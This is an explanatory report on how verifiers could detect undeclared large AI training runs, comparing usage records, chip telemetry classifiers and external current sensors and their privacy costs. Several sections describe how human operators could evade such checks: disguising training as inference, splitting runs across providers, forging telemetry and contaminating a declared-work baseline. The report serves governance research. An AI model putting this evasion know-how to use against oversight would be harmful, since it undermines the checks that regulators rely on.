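# What verifiers of AI compute rules can detect at each level of access, and what each level costs in privacy

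## What a verifier must detect and what it may be allowed to see

Verifying AI compute rules means checking whether an organisation that runs large numbers of AI chips keeps to agreed limits on what it computes with them. The verifier is the party that checks, for instance a domestic regulator, a foreign government or an international agency. The operator is the organisation it checks, which can be an AI company, a cloud provider or a state. Many papers call the operator the prover, a term from computer security.

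The limits usually apply to training, the computation that produces an AI model, and not to inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. A typical rule forbids any undeclared training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a rule as one of three example goals, because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk a model poses and policymakers already count in operations.

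The best-known thresholds are American and European. US Executive Order 14110, which took effect in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government any training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. It was rescinded in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and puts further duties on its developer. Compliance with such rules starts from developers' own reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, finds that American, European and Chinese rules all require self-reporting, and warns that it does not replace outside checks.

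No international agreement known to be in force in December 2026 gives a verifier technical access to another country's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight schemes for such agreements, all of which are proposals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

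Runs near these thresholds need many chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early, widely cited proposal, gives the minimum number as H/(aT), where H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip completes per day, and T is the length of the run in days. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly the rate of NVIDIA's H100 in large training jobs, completes about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days therefore needs about 32,000 such chips, and a run of 10^25 needs about 3,200. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, limits its analysis to runs of around this scale, which use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

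Baker and colleagues also divide the verifier's task into parts. Operators declare what their chips did in a given period (the declared workload), and the verifier must establish that these declarations are accurate and that the declared work complies with the rule. It must then establish that the chips in known data centres did no other large-scale work, by checking that the declared workloads add up to all the computation the chips could have done (compute accounting). Finally, it must establish that the operator has no other large stock of chips. A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because an operator set on cheating will choose the part where it is least likely to be caught.

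Power meters and network devices can only measure chips whose location the verifier already knows, so finding undeclared facilities is a separate detection problem. That search relies on satellite images, sales records, chip tracking and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips. By the arithmetic above, a 90-day run at the European threshold fits in a site a third that size. The two expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

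### The training step

A model is a large set of numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them in many repeated steps. A step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compare its predictions with the correct answers. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to compute the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. In a large run, many chips hold copies of the model and each copy handles a share of the batch, so the chips must exchange and average their gradients before the weights can be updated. The step ends with an optimiser update, which uses the averaged gradients to adjust the weights.

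Inference needs only the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single chip and found that the optimiser update most clearly distinguishes training from inference. They attribute this to memory speed, which probably limits the update and leaves it electrically quieter than the passes around it.

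Training uses more energy than inference on the same data because it adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A training step therefore takes around three times as much computation, and Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint that no software can remove. Total energy alone is not enough to identify training, because a chip that serves three times as many inference requests uses about as much. The timing of changes in power is more informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a data centre in which power rises during the forward and backward passes and drops while the chips exchange gradients, about once a second. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster at the same time. Inference has no comparable cycle because serving software adds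 and removes requests continually.

Training also uses more memory than inference. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum for a common set-up as 12 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for running averages that the optimiser keeps. Training a model with 70 billion parameters this way takes at least 840 gigabytes, about the memory of six NVIDIA H200 chips, before counting intermediate results. Of this, inference must load only the weights, which take 140 gigabytes. The extra data can be kept off the AI chip (MegaTrain stores it in the host computer), so a reading of chip memory is only a rough guide to whether a model is being trained.

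Training and inference differ even more in communication. Training produces as many gradients as there are weights, so one full set for the same model comes to 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and every copy of the model has to contribute to the average at every step. A written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes inference traffic as thin and sparse compared with training traffic. This holds best between groups of chips. Within a group, inference on a large model also needs fast links, because no single chip can hold the model. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside, which can carry the words of an answer but is too slow for gradients.

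### Levels of access

A verifier could look for these differences at several depths. The table orders the levels by how much of the operator's work they expose.

| Level of access | What the verifier sees | Who controls the measuring device |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records and chip counters | Chip-hours, chip types, and the chips' own readings of power, temperature, utilisation and memory | The operator, or the cloud provider where a customer is under suspicion |
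| External sensors | Current, power, heat or other physical traces | The verifier |
| Traffic shape | Volume, timing and routing of data between chips | The verifier, usually with a device that both sides have inspected |
| Traffic content | Prompts, outputs, gradients or weights in transit | Both sides jointly, through a device that each has inspected |
| Training code and records | Code, data order, settings and saved weights | The operator produces the records; the verifier tests them on computers that both sides trust |

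Checking usage records intrudes least on privacy because the records already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what cloud providers collect for commercial reasons, including chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power draw. It also notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers, and that none cover chips a company keeps on its own premises.

Telemetry counters, the readings that a chip reports about itself, give more detail. Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine of them once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory in use. Counters and usage records together make up hardware metadata, which describes how chips are used but does not include the code or data they process. A verifier can trust the counters more when the suspect is a customer renting chips, who does not control the provider's underlying software and cannot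 easily alter the readings. An owner of chips controls all of that software, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such an operator could forge the readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents tampering.

Measurements from external sensors reach the verifier without passing through the operator's chips or software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) mentions a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera. Each picks up a side channel, meaning a physical or timing trace of the computation. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe on the chip's power supply would probably need continuous on-site monitoring by the authority. Sensors expose little about a model, but they require the operator to let outsiders into the building, which a military site may find harder to accept than disclosing model details.

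Power readings and traffic shape don't show what happens inside a computation, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out for tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors. They may be enough to check a rule on the amount of training, but a verifier needs access to content or code to check a rule on which data a developer may use or which safety tests a model must pass.

A verifier with access to traffic content does not have to read it. A network tap can copy the traffic on a link or fingerprint it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Each hash is a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it. If later asked, the operator must show that its declared workloads correspond to the hashed traffic. *A system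 overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. In that design, only random samples of the committed records are examined, on computers cut off from outside networks.

The last level is access to training records, also called training transcripts, which document the code, data order, settings and saved weights of a training run. A verifier can use them for re-execution, which means running part of a declared workload again to check whether it gives the recorded result.

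Baker and colleagues cover many of the same methods but group them into layers that could work independently, rather than by how much each exposes. Their six layers are security features built into the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They argue that a full version of each could verify compliance more or less on its own, so using several would provide redundancy. The last three involve no measuring device, and states could start them soonest. The technical layers could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues consider the security problems of on-chip features especially severe, even though these features would offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing.

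### What confidentiality protects

Even operators who follow the rules have reasons to refuse deep access. The most obvious is to protect their model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for its training, and 140 gigabytes of weights fit on an ordinary disk. Algorithmic methods, including the model's design, training code and settings, take up even less space and also help a competitor build the next model. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as the core property of AI laboratories.

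Customer data belongs to people who are not party to any agreement. Prompts and outputs can hold medical questions, legal drafts or company plans, and training data may contain personal information. Military and state users also have secrets to protect, including the content of an intelligence agency's requests and perhaps their number or timing. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will run sensitive work on AI systems subject to a treaty, so verification has to be compatible with their secrecy. The openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure, a conflict they call the transparency-security tradeoff.

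Sources disagree about the level of access at which this conflict begins. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of chip ownership much less sensitive than declarations of chip use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious and thinks even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. The Cold War precedent supports Baker and colleagues on location, but it is less relevant to a continuous record of how heavily a data centre is used.

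### Detection rates, false alarms and sampling

A test's detection rate is the share of actual violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant activity it flags. In a baseline trial on pooled data from nine types of chip, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% for training and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Either figure means little without the other, because both depend on a cut-off that the user sets. The classifier gives each reading a probability of being training and flags those above the cut-off, so a regulator who wants to miss as few violations as possible can lower it and accept more false alarms.

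Both numbers also depend on the length of time they cover. Kimpson and colleagues tested five-minute windows of simulated data-centre power at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such windows, so a fully compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day, and a verifier could not treat each alarm as a violation. They therefore added a second test that combines evidence across windows, with a false-alarm rate set at 0.1% for the whole run. The most effective concealment method they tried escaped detection in 73% of windows, but the whole-run test still flagged 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The concealment also raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%.

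The remaining 13% of runs escaped detection because windows from the same run are not independent. If they were, a run that escapes 73% of windows should trip the test nearly eighty times a day. But a run keeps its rhythm from one window to the next, and some rhythms are hard to detect in any window. For about one run in eight, the evidence did not build up on average, so longer observation would not have helped. A whole-run detection rate has to come from a test on whole runs, because extrapolating from short windows overstates it.

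For tests that run continuously, false alarms are counted per hour. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded current from a chip and flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training. Run continuously, the method caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, and how much that rate matters in practice depends on how many chips the verifier watches and how rare violations are.

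Chips and records are too numerous for a verifier to inspect one by one, so checks on them rely on random samples. If illicit activity makes up a fraction f of the total, one random check misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one piece of it is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose an operator owns a million chips and uses 32,000 of them for the 90-day run of 10^26 operations described above, so f is 0.032. Ten random checks during the run have a 28% chance of hitting at least one of those chips, and a hundred checks have a 96% chance. Slowing the run down barely helps the operator. Over 180 days, the run needs half as many chips, but a verifier checking at the same rate makes 200 checks instead of 100, so the chance of hitting one is still 96%.

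A hit counts only if the verifier recognises what it has found. Shavit's version of the formula therefore multiplies f by the probability that a chip used in the run holds a saved copy of the weights. If that probability is one half, the hundred checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 96%. The operator must also have no way of knowing which items the verifier will draw. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to fabricated segments of training records, on the condition that the draws stay hidden until the operator has committed to the run. The formula roughly matched the paper's measurements, though the models tested had at most 500,000 parameters.

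Sampling is poor at detecting small violations. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the example of an audit that draws each record with a probability of one in ten. If there are fifty bad records, the audit almost always draws at least one of them, but if there is only one, the audit misses it nine times out of ten.

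## The case for usage records and chip counters

Usage records cover every chip-hour that a cloud provider sells, so they leave less to chance than random sampling. Supporters of this level of access argue that a verifier could enforce a rule on training mostly with these records and the chips' own counters, and look more closely only at customers or chips whose records seem suspicious.

### What cloud providers know

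*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering law. A provider would identify its customers, record how much computation they use, check what they declare about it and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. The paper concludes that providers can probably tell from data they already hold what kind of work a customer ran, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computation it took.

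How much computation a customer used is easier to determine than what it was used for. For example, a customer billed for 300 H100 chips over 90 days has paid for about a hundredth of the computation in a run of 10^26 operations. Invoices alone therefore rule out most customers. To tell what the rest were doing, a provider can use technical data such as the bandwidth between servers and the data entering and leaving the cluster. Some providers also record how busy each chip is.

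Checking some rules takes more than usage records and chip counters. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot check which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing, in which the hardware certifies facts about a job without revealing the rest, will eventually make these checks possible.

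A more serious limit is that many leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use of its own chips. The company would then keep the records used to check its own compliance, and the regulator would lose the independent source that made the cloud provider useful.

### Runs split across providers

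A threshold on the size of a training run gives developers a reason to split a run into pieces below it. Banks call the equivalent practice structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect compute structuring largely with data they already hold. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that each provider knows who its customers are, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, using customer codes instead of legal names.

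Seferis and Fist's scheme first sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds the cut-offs on all three measures, and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. It clears a job that is below all three. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a cut-off of 10^24 for a single job, so that a run divided into a hundred equal pieces would still show up.

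The next step adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The regulator inspects the customer if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. The second test stops a customer from gaining much by training slowly. Seferis and Fist do not try to make a hidden run impossible, because they reason that a model that takes more than three years to train will be out of date when it is finished.

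Seferis and Fist base their case for the scheme on the properties of training and report no trial of it on real providers' data. Their main premise is that disguising a training job can add activity but cannot remove the computation and communication that training needs. This is a persuasive reason to think the scheme would miss few violations, but it does not limit false alarms. About 2,600 H100s running at their usual speed can perform 10^26 operations in three years, so any company that serves a popular model on more chips than that would qualify for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies operate at such a scale and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run. The inspector still needs a way to tell those companies' inference from training.

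Their case is weaker for pieces that run at the same time but hardly communicate. Ordinary training exchanges gradients constantly, and this traffic is hard to hide between sites. Experiments with low-communication training have cut it about 500-fold, though only for models with up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still be visible at frontier scale. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one exchange every 500 steps still means sending 140 gigabytes at regular intervals, whereas a normal training job sends almost nothing to the outside. They concede that their scheme would fail if parts of a frontier model could be trained almost independently and merged at the end.

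Researchers disagree about how close that is. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect low-communication methods to make split runs more likely and to make training harder to detect and shut down. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that developers could train at frontier scale on scattered hardware arranged to fall outside registration rules. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is less pessimistic. It argues that building many small data centres would cost so much that only a handful of companies could do it, leaving few companies to watch, and that cloud providers could share data to catch a customer who splits a run between them.

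For rented chips, the calmer view seems right for now. If a regulator can no longer use traffic between jobs to tell which jobs are related, it could add up all of a customer's jobs and accept more false alarms from customers whose jobs are unrelated. This works only if providers can tell when several accounts belong to the same customer, and only for chips whose use a provider records.

### Company logs and outside audits

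When a developer owns its chips, the usage records have to come from the developer. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on audited reports of how companies use their computing power. Without these reports, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors, like treaty verifiers, would have to detect false declarations and hidden chips.

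*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a system for reporting how a company uses its compute. The company logs every job in chip-hours, together with who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. It converts the hours to a common unit, because a GB200 does more work in an hour than an H100, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. It then separates capabilities work, meaning anything that helps produce more capable models, from everything else. About every two weeks, it publishes a report showing the share of compute that went to each, and an outside auditor verifies the shares. The report also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company counts as non-capabilities work, so that readers can judge the labels for themselves.

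Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives might mislead the auditor, or staff might hide work from the executives. People could also gradually label more work under the more convenient category without lying outright. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

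Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. In their example, a slowdown would cut capabilities research from about two-thirds of a company's computing power to 20%, and a 6% error is small compared with that cut. A cap on individual runs is harder to enforce this way. If the error is a share of all the company's chips, a 6% error at a company with a million H100s is 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about 48 days. Audited logs are therefore better suited to limiting how a company divides its computing power than to banning single large runs, at least at the biggest companies.

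Usage records also reveal more than a cloud provider's records. The public would see only percentages and short project descriptions, but the underlying log identifies the code and datasets used in each research job. It also identifies inference transcripts, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping them. An auditor who follows up those entries has close to the deepest level of access.

Usage logs have a similar appeal for agreements between states. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* discusses a possible agreement between the United States and China. It describes monitoring computing resources as the most straightforward form of verification, because an agreement could require known data centres to hand over their usage logs. It also warns of the tradeoff between transparency and security. Neither government is likely to accept the other's logs without independent evidence that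 they are true, and the chips' own counters are the cheapest candidate for providing it.

### Telling training from inference with nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much those counters can show. Once a second, they took nine readings from NVML, a software library for managing NVIDIA chips, including how busy the processor and memory were and how much data passed between the chip and its host computer. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the chip. An earlier method based on detailed performance profiling added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, too much for continuous use.

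Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total.

To classify a run, they cut its readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and computed 166 features for each window, including average power, how regularly the power fluctuates and how quickly memory fills up. A random forest then combines the results of 400 decision trees to estimate the probability that the window shows training. Each tree checks the features against a series of yes-or-no tests chosen using a random selection of labelled examples.

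In the version meant for real use, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and a second separates training from inference. The second ignores absolute levels of power and memory, which vary from chip to chip. It relies on patterns over time, because a single snapshot of a chip would often not be enough to tell training from inference. On one H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups that involved no training and found that 35% had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

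Across all nine chip models, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. Rahman and Tajdari also trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, and accuracy was at least 99.4% whichever model they left out. A regulator would therefore not need to collect examples from each new chip before monitoring it.

The classifier's false-alarm rate of about 3% is still high for a large site. With 10,000 chips running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 at any given moment, so a verifier would have to combine readings over time and across chips. The rate may also differ in practice, because the tests did not include inference servers that handle many users at once, which much of a compliant data centre would be running.

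After starting with ordinary workloads, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds devising new disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses and retraining it on the results. They produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would perform on an unfamiliar disguise, they left out one family at a time, trained it on the rest and tested it on the missing family. The ranges below run from the hardest disguise in each round to the easiest.

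| Round | Detection rate before retraining | After retraining, disguise already seen | After retraining, disguise not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, single chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The last column, which covers disguises the classifier had not seen before, is a better guide than the perfect scores for disguises it had already seen. A verifier can retrain on a disguise only after obtaining examples of it, and a successful evader will not supply any. Excluding round five, the classifier caught an average of 95.2% of training under new disguises, with an upward trend over the first four rounds.

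The multi-chip results are the most encouraging for a rule on large runs. Rahman and Tajdari tried four disguises on servers with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6% of the activity each time. They attribute this to the communication between chips, which follows different patterns in training and inference and gives the evader more to hide. In a large run, an operator would have to keep up the disguise on every chip for months.

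The experiments used eight chips in one server, and the results may not hold for a large cluster, whose servers communicate over different links from those inside each server. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, but they did not test this. They also did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, or evaders who write their own low-level code for the chip.

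### An evader who knows the detector

In round five, the evader could examine the classifier from round four and escaped it up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on some of these attacks and tested it on others. It then detected 87% of the disguised activity when the evader was training a full model, and 43% when the evader was doing light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

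Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. The comparison is fair for a national regulator that watches cloud customers, because it can keep its classifier secret, just as a tax authority does not publish its rules for choosing which returns to audit.

A rival state, by contrast, is unlikely to let a foreign monitoring program into its data centres without inspecting it, since it might be used to spy. It would also reject an accusation based on a test it had never examined. Each side would therefore insist on knowing how the detector works before agreeing to it. Evaders would normally have that knowledge, so the 43% and 87% figures would describe ordinary operation. Rahman and Tajdari have already released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, so anyone planning to evade this version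 can study it first.

One answer is that evasion slows training even when it works, because mixing in other activity leaves less of the chip's time for training. Rahman and Tajdari believe this makes hidden runs uneconomic at frontier scale, but they have not measured the slowdown for an informed evader and list it as a question for further research. A large slowdown might deter a company, but a government that sees an advanced model as a matter of national security could decide to spend more and wait longer.

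Another answer is to publish the algorithm but keep secret which chips the verifier will examine closely, and when. This makes it harder for an operator to prepare for a particular check, but it is less effective against one who keeps the same disguise running all the time.

The 43% figure also overstates the problem for a cap on large runs, because light fine-tuning takes far less computation than training a frontier model. The 87% is more relevant to such a cap, but the four multi-chip disguises date from round four, before the evader had seen the classifier. The study's best and worst results therefore come from different conditions, and no one knows how well an informed evader could hide a run on thousands of chips. A verifier also cannot extrapolate from 87% in short windows to the detection rate for a whole run.

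A verifier could instead use a detector trained without examples of evasion. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 study of a single chip, describes one trained only on power readings from Llama training runs. It recognised training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, as close to that pattern. Inference and the training of an image classifier were further away, and BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Such a test can help confirm that a declared training run is really language-model training. It is much weaker against hidden training, because an evader only has to make its power readings look unlike the reference. Kimpson's method also needs no examples of evasion, but it measures current with a sensor outside the chip.

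### When the counters can be trusted

All these detection rates assume that the readings are genuine. The readings seem to be accurate when nobody interferes with them. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a meter at the wall socket, and in ordinary workloads the two rose almost one for one. But an operator who owns the chips could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari name three conditions for trusting readings from such an operator, and software alone cannot guarantee any of them.

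The first is a tamper-resistant reading path. The monitoring program must read the values from a protected part of the chip, because otherwise an operator with full control of the computer can return invented ones. The chip must then sign each reading with a key built into the hardware before sending it to the verifier. The signature must cover a number that changes each time, so that the operator cannot replay old readings from a permitted job. Finally, the monitor needs a secure start-up, in which the hardware checks that the program and its classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

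Current chips do not meet these conditions. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in way to seal its usage logs or protect its counters from the host computer. They are also sceptical of the protected areas that chip makers offer for sensitive programs, because researchers have repeatedly broken them. Whether future hardware could resist a determined state is a wider question about hardware guarantees, but the answer determines how far the results on counters apply outside the cloud.

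Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that might still be reliable when neither the host nor the chip can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. In one version, the chip has to find a number whose hash falls below a target. It can do this only by trial and error, but the verifier can check the answer in a single step. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer. On a T4, a small NVIDIA data-centre chip, the puzzle took an average of 19 seconds when nothing else was running, 33 seconds alongside a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 52 seconds alongside one with about 7 billion.

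Finding the number is partly luck, so the times vary widely around these averages. If they follow the exponential pattern that Monfared and colleagues observed, the chip running the larger model would still find it in under 19 seconds about three times in ten. The verifier therefore has to average the times from many puzzles before drawing a conclusion, and each puzzle takes power and computing time that the operator could have used for permitted work.

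A second kind of test needs less power. The verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash computed from that data and a fresh random number. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection and the answer arrives late. The main burden on the operator is that the reserved memory is unavailable for other work.

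Monfared and colleagues present these signals as indicators, not proofs. The signals show that a chip is busy or that its memory is being used for something else, but they do not distinguish training from inference. They are therefore most useful for chips that the operator has declared idle, where any substantial activity contradicts the declaration. A slow answer is expected from a chip that is openly serving users, and the verifier would still need trustworthy counters or other evidence to find out what the chip is computing.

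## The case for power and current sensors outside the operator's control

Every computation draws current, so a verifier can measure that current with its own sensors instead of relying on readings that an operator could forge. Supporters of external sensors think they are a better starting point than counters when a state or company runs its own data centres.

Baker and colleagues add a practical reason for keeping the sensors separate from the AI chips. Chip makers compete on speed, and stronger security can slow a chip down or delay its release. They usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip and come from suppliers the verifier trusts. The verifier can also fit it to chips already in use.

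The operator has to trust the sensor too, because it might conceal equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The operator would scan every sensor, take apart a random sample and keep the sensors off the internet. To protect the verifier, the sensors would have tamper-evident casings, and inspectors would regularly check a sample of them.

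### How training shows in power draw

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a production job on racks of H100s, and they show the alternation between computing and exchanging gradients. A chip draws close to its rated maximum while it computes, and can fall close to idle power while it communicates. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (Hz). In the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

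Conventional data centres run millions of small, unrelated jobs, so their total power changes over minutes or hours. But a large training cluster may shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power-smoothing equipment. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows a similar pattern in eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their power followed a square wave, with regular drops on all eight at once.

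The training rhythm is easier to detect in larger clusters. If the power draw of N chips rises and falls together, the swing in their total power is N times that of one chip. Independent fluctuations, such as those of N servers answering different users, partly cancel out and grow only with √N. With 10,000 chips, the training rhythm is therefore 100 times larger relative to these fluctuations than on one chip. A chip working alone hardly shows the rhythm, because it has no other chips to wait for. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a variation of only a few watts in a draw of about 370 watts, so a sensor on one chip has to use a different signal.

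### A fast probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They sampled it about ten million times a second in five-second recordings. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it picks up the pattern of a computation but not the total power.

They made 930 recordings. They recorded inference and three kinds of training ten times each on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 recordings covered an idle chip and 24 kinds of non-AI computation, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. When tested on models it had not seen, a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's classified 97% of recordings correctly, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training. On a single chip, the optimiser update reveals training because it appears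 in the recording as a short dip at the end of each step.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the dip of a single optimiser update raised detection under the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They designed it for that disguise, so this result is little evidence of how well the rule would work against an operator who knew about it.

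The study's inference recordings are a weak point because the models only read text, whereas a chip serving users also writes it. In a follow-up, Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's data and applied them to new recordings from an H200. The version trained without disguised runs missed one disguised run entirely. The version trained with them caught that run, but also labelled every window of permitted prompt-reading as training. Part of the gap may come from differences in equipment, since the rebuilt classifier was only 91% accurate even on the original data. Still, a verifier could not expect the 97% measured on one chip in one laboratory to hold elsewhere.

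### Learning only from declared work

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the chip's current during that work as a reference, and software later flags any departure from it. Scher and Thiergart had proposed such a check, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with external sensors. The method should be harder to evade than a classifier, because hidden training has to look like the declared work, not just unlike training.

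The study covers 23.4 hours on one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and idling. For each five-second window, the software computes 25 features of the current, then applies an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one window from the rest. An unusual window takes few splits to separate and gets a high score. The software flags windows that score above a cut-off, which Kimpson set so that 5% of a second batch of declared recordings would exceed it. It raises an alarm when three out of five windows are flagged.

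The detection rate of at least 99.9% mentioned earlier includes disguised training. There was only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of them. There were no false alarms during the half hour when it generated text, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate of six an hour.

If the operator secretly trains while the verifier records the reference, the method can later miss training entirely, for either of two reasons. The first batch of recordings defines normal work, and when training made up 7% of that batch, the software classified all full training as normal. The second batch sets the cut-off. Because 5% of this batch must score above the cut-off, including about 5% training in it raises the cut-off into the range of training scores. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work was enough to hide the best-disguised run completely.

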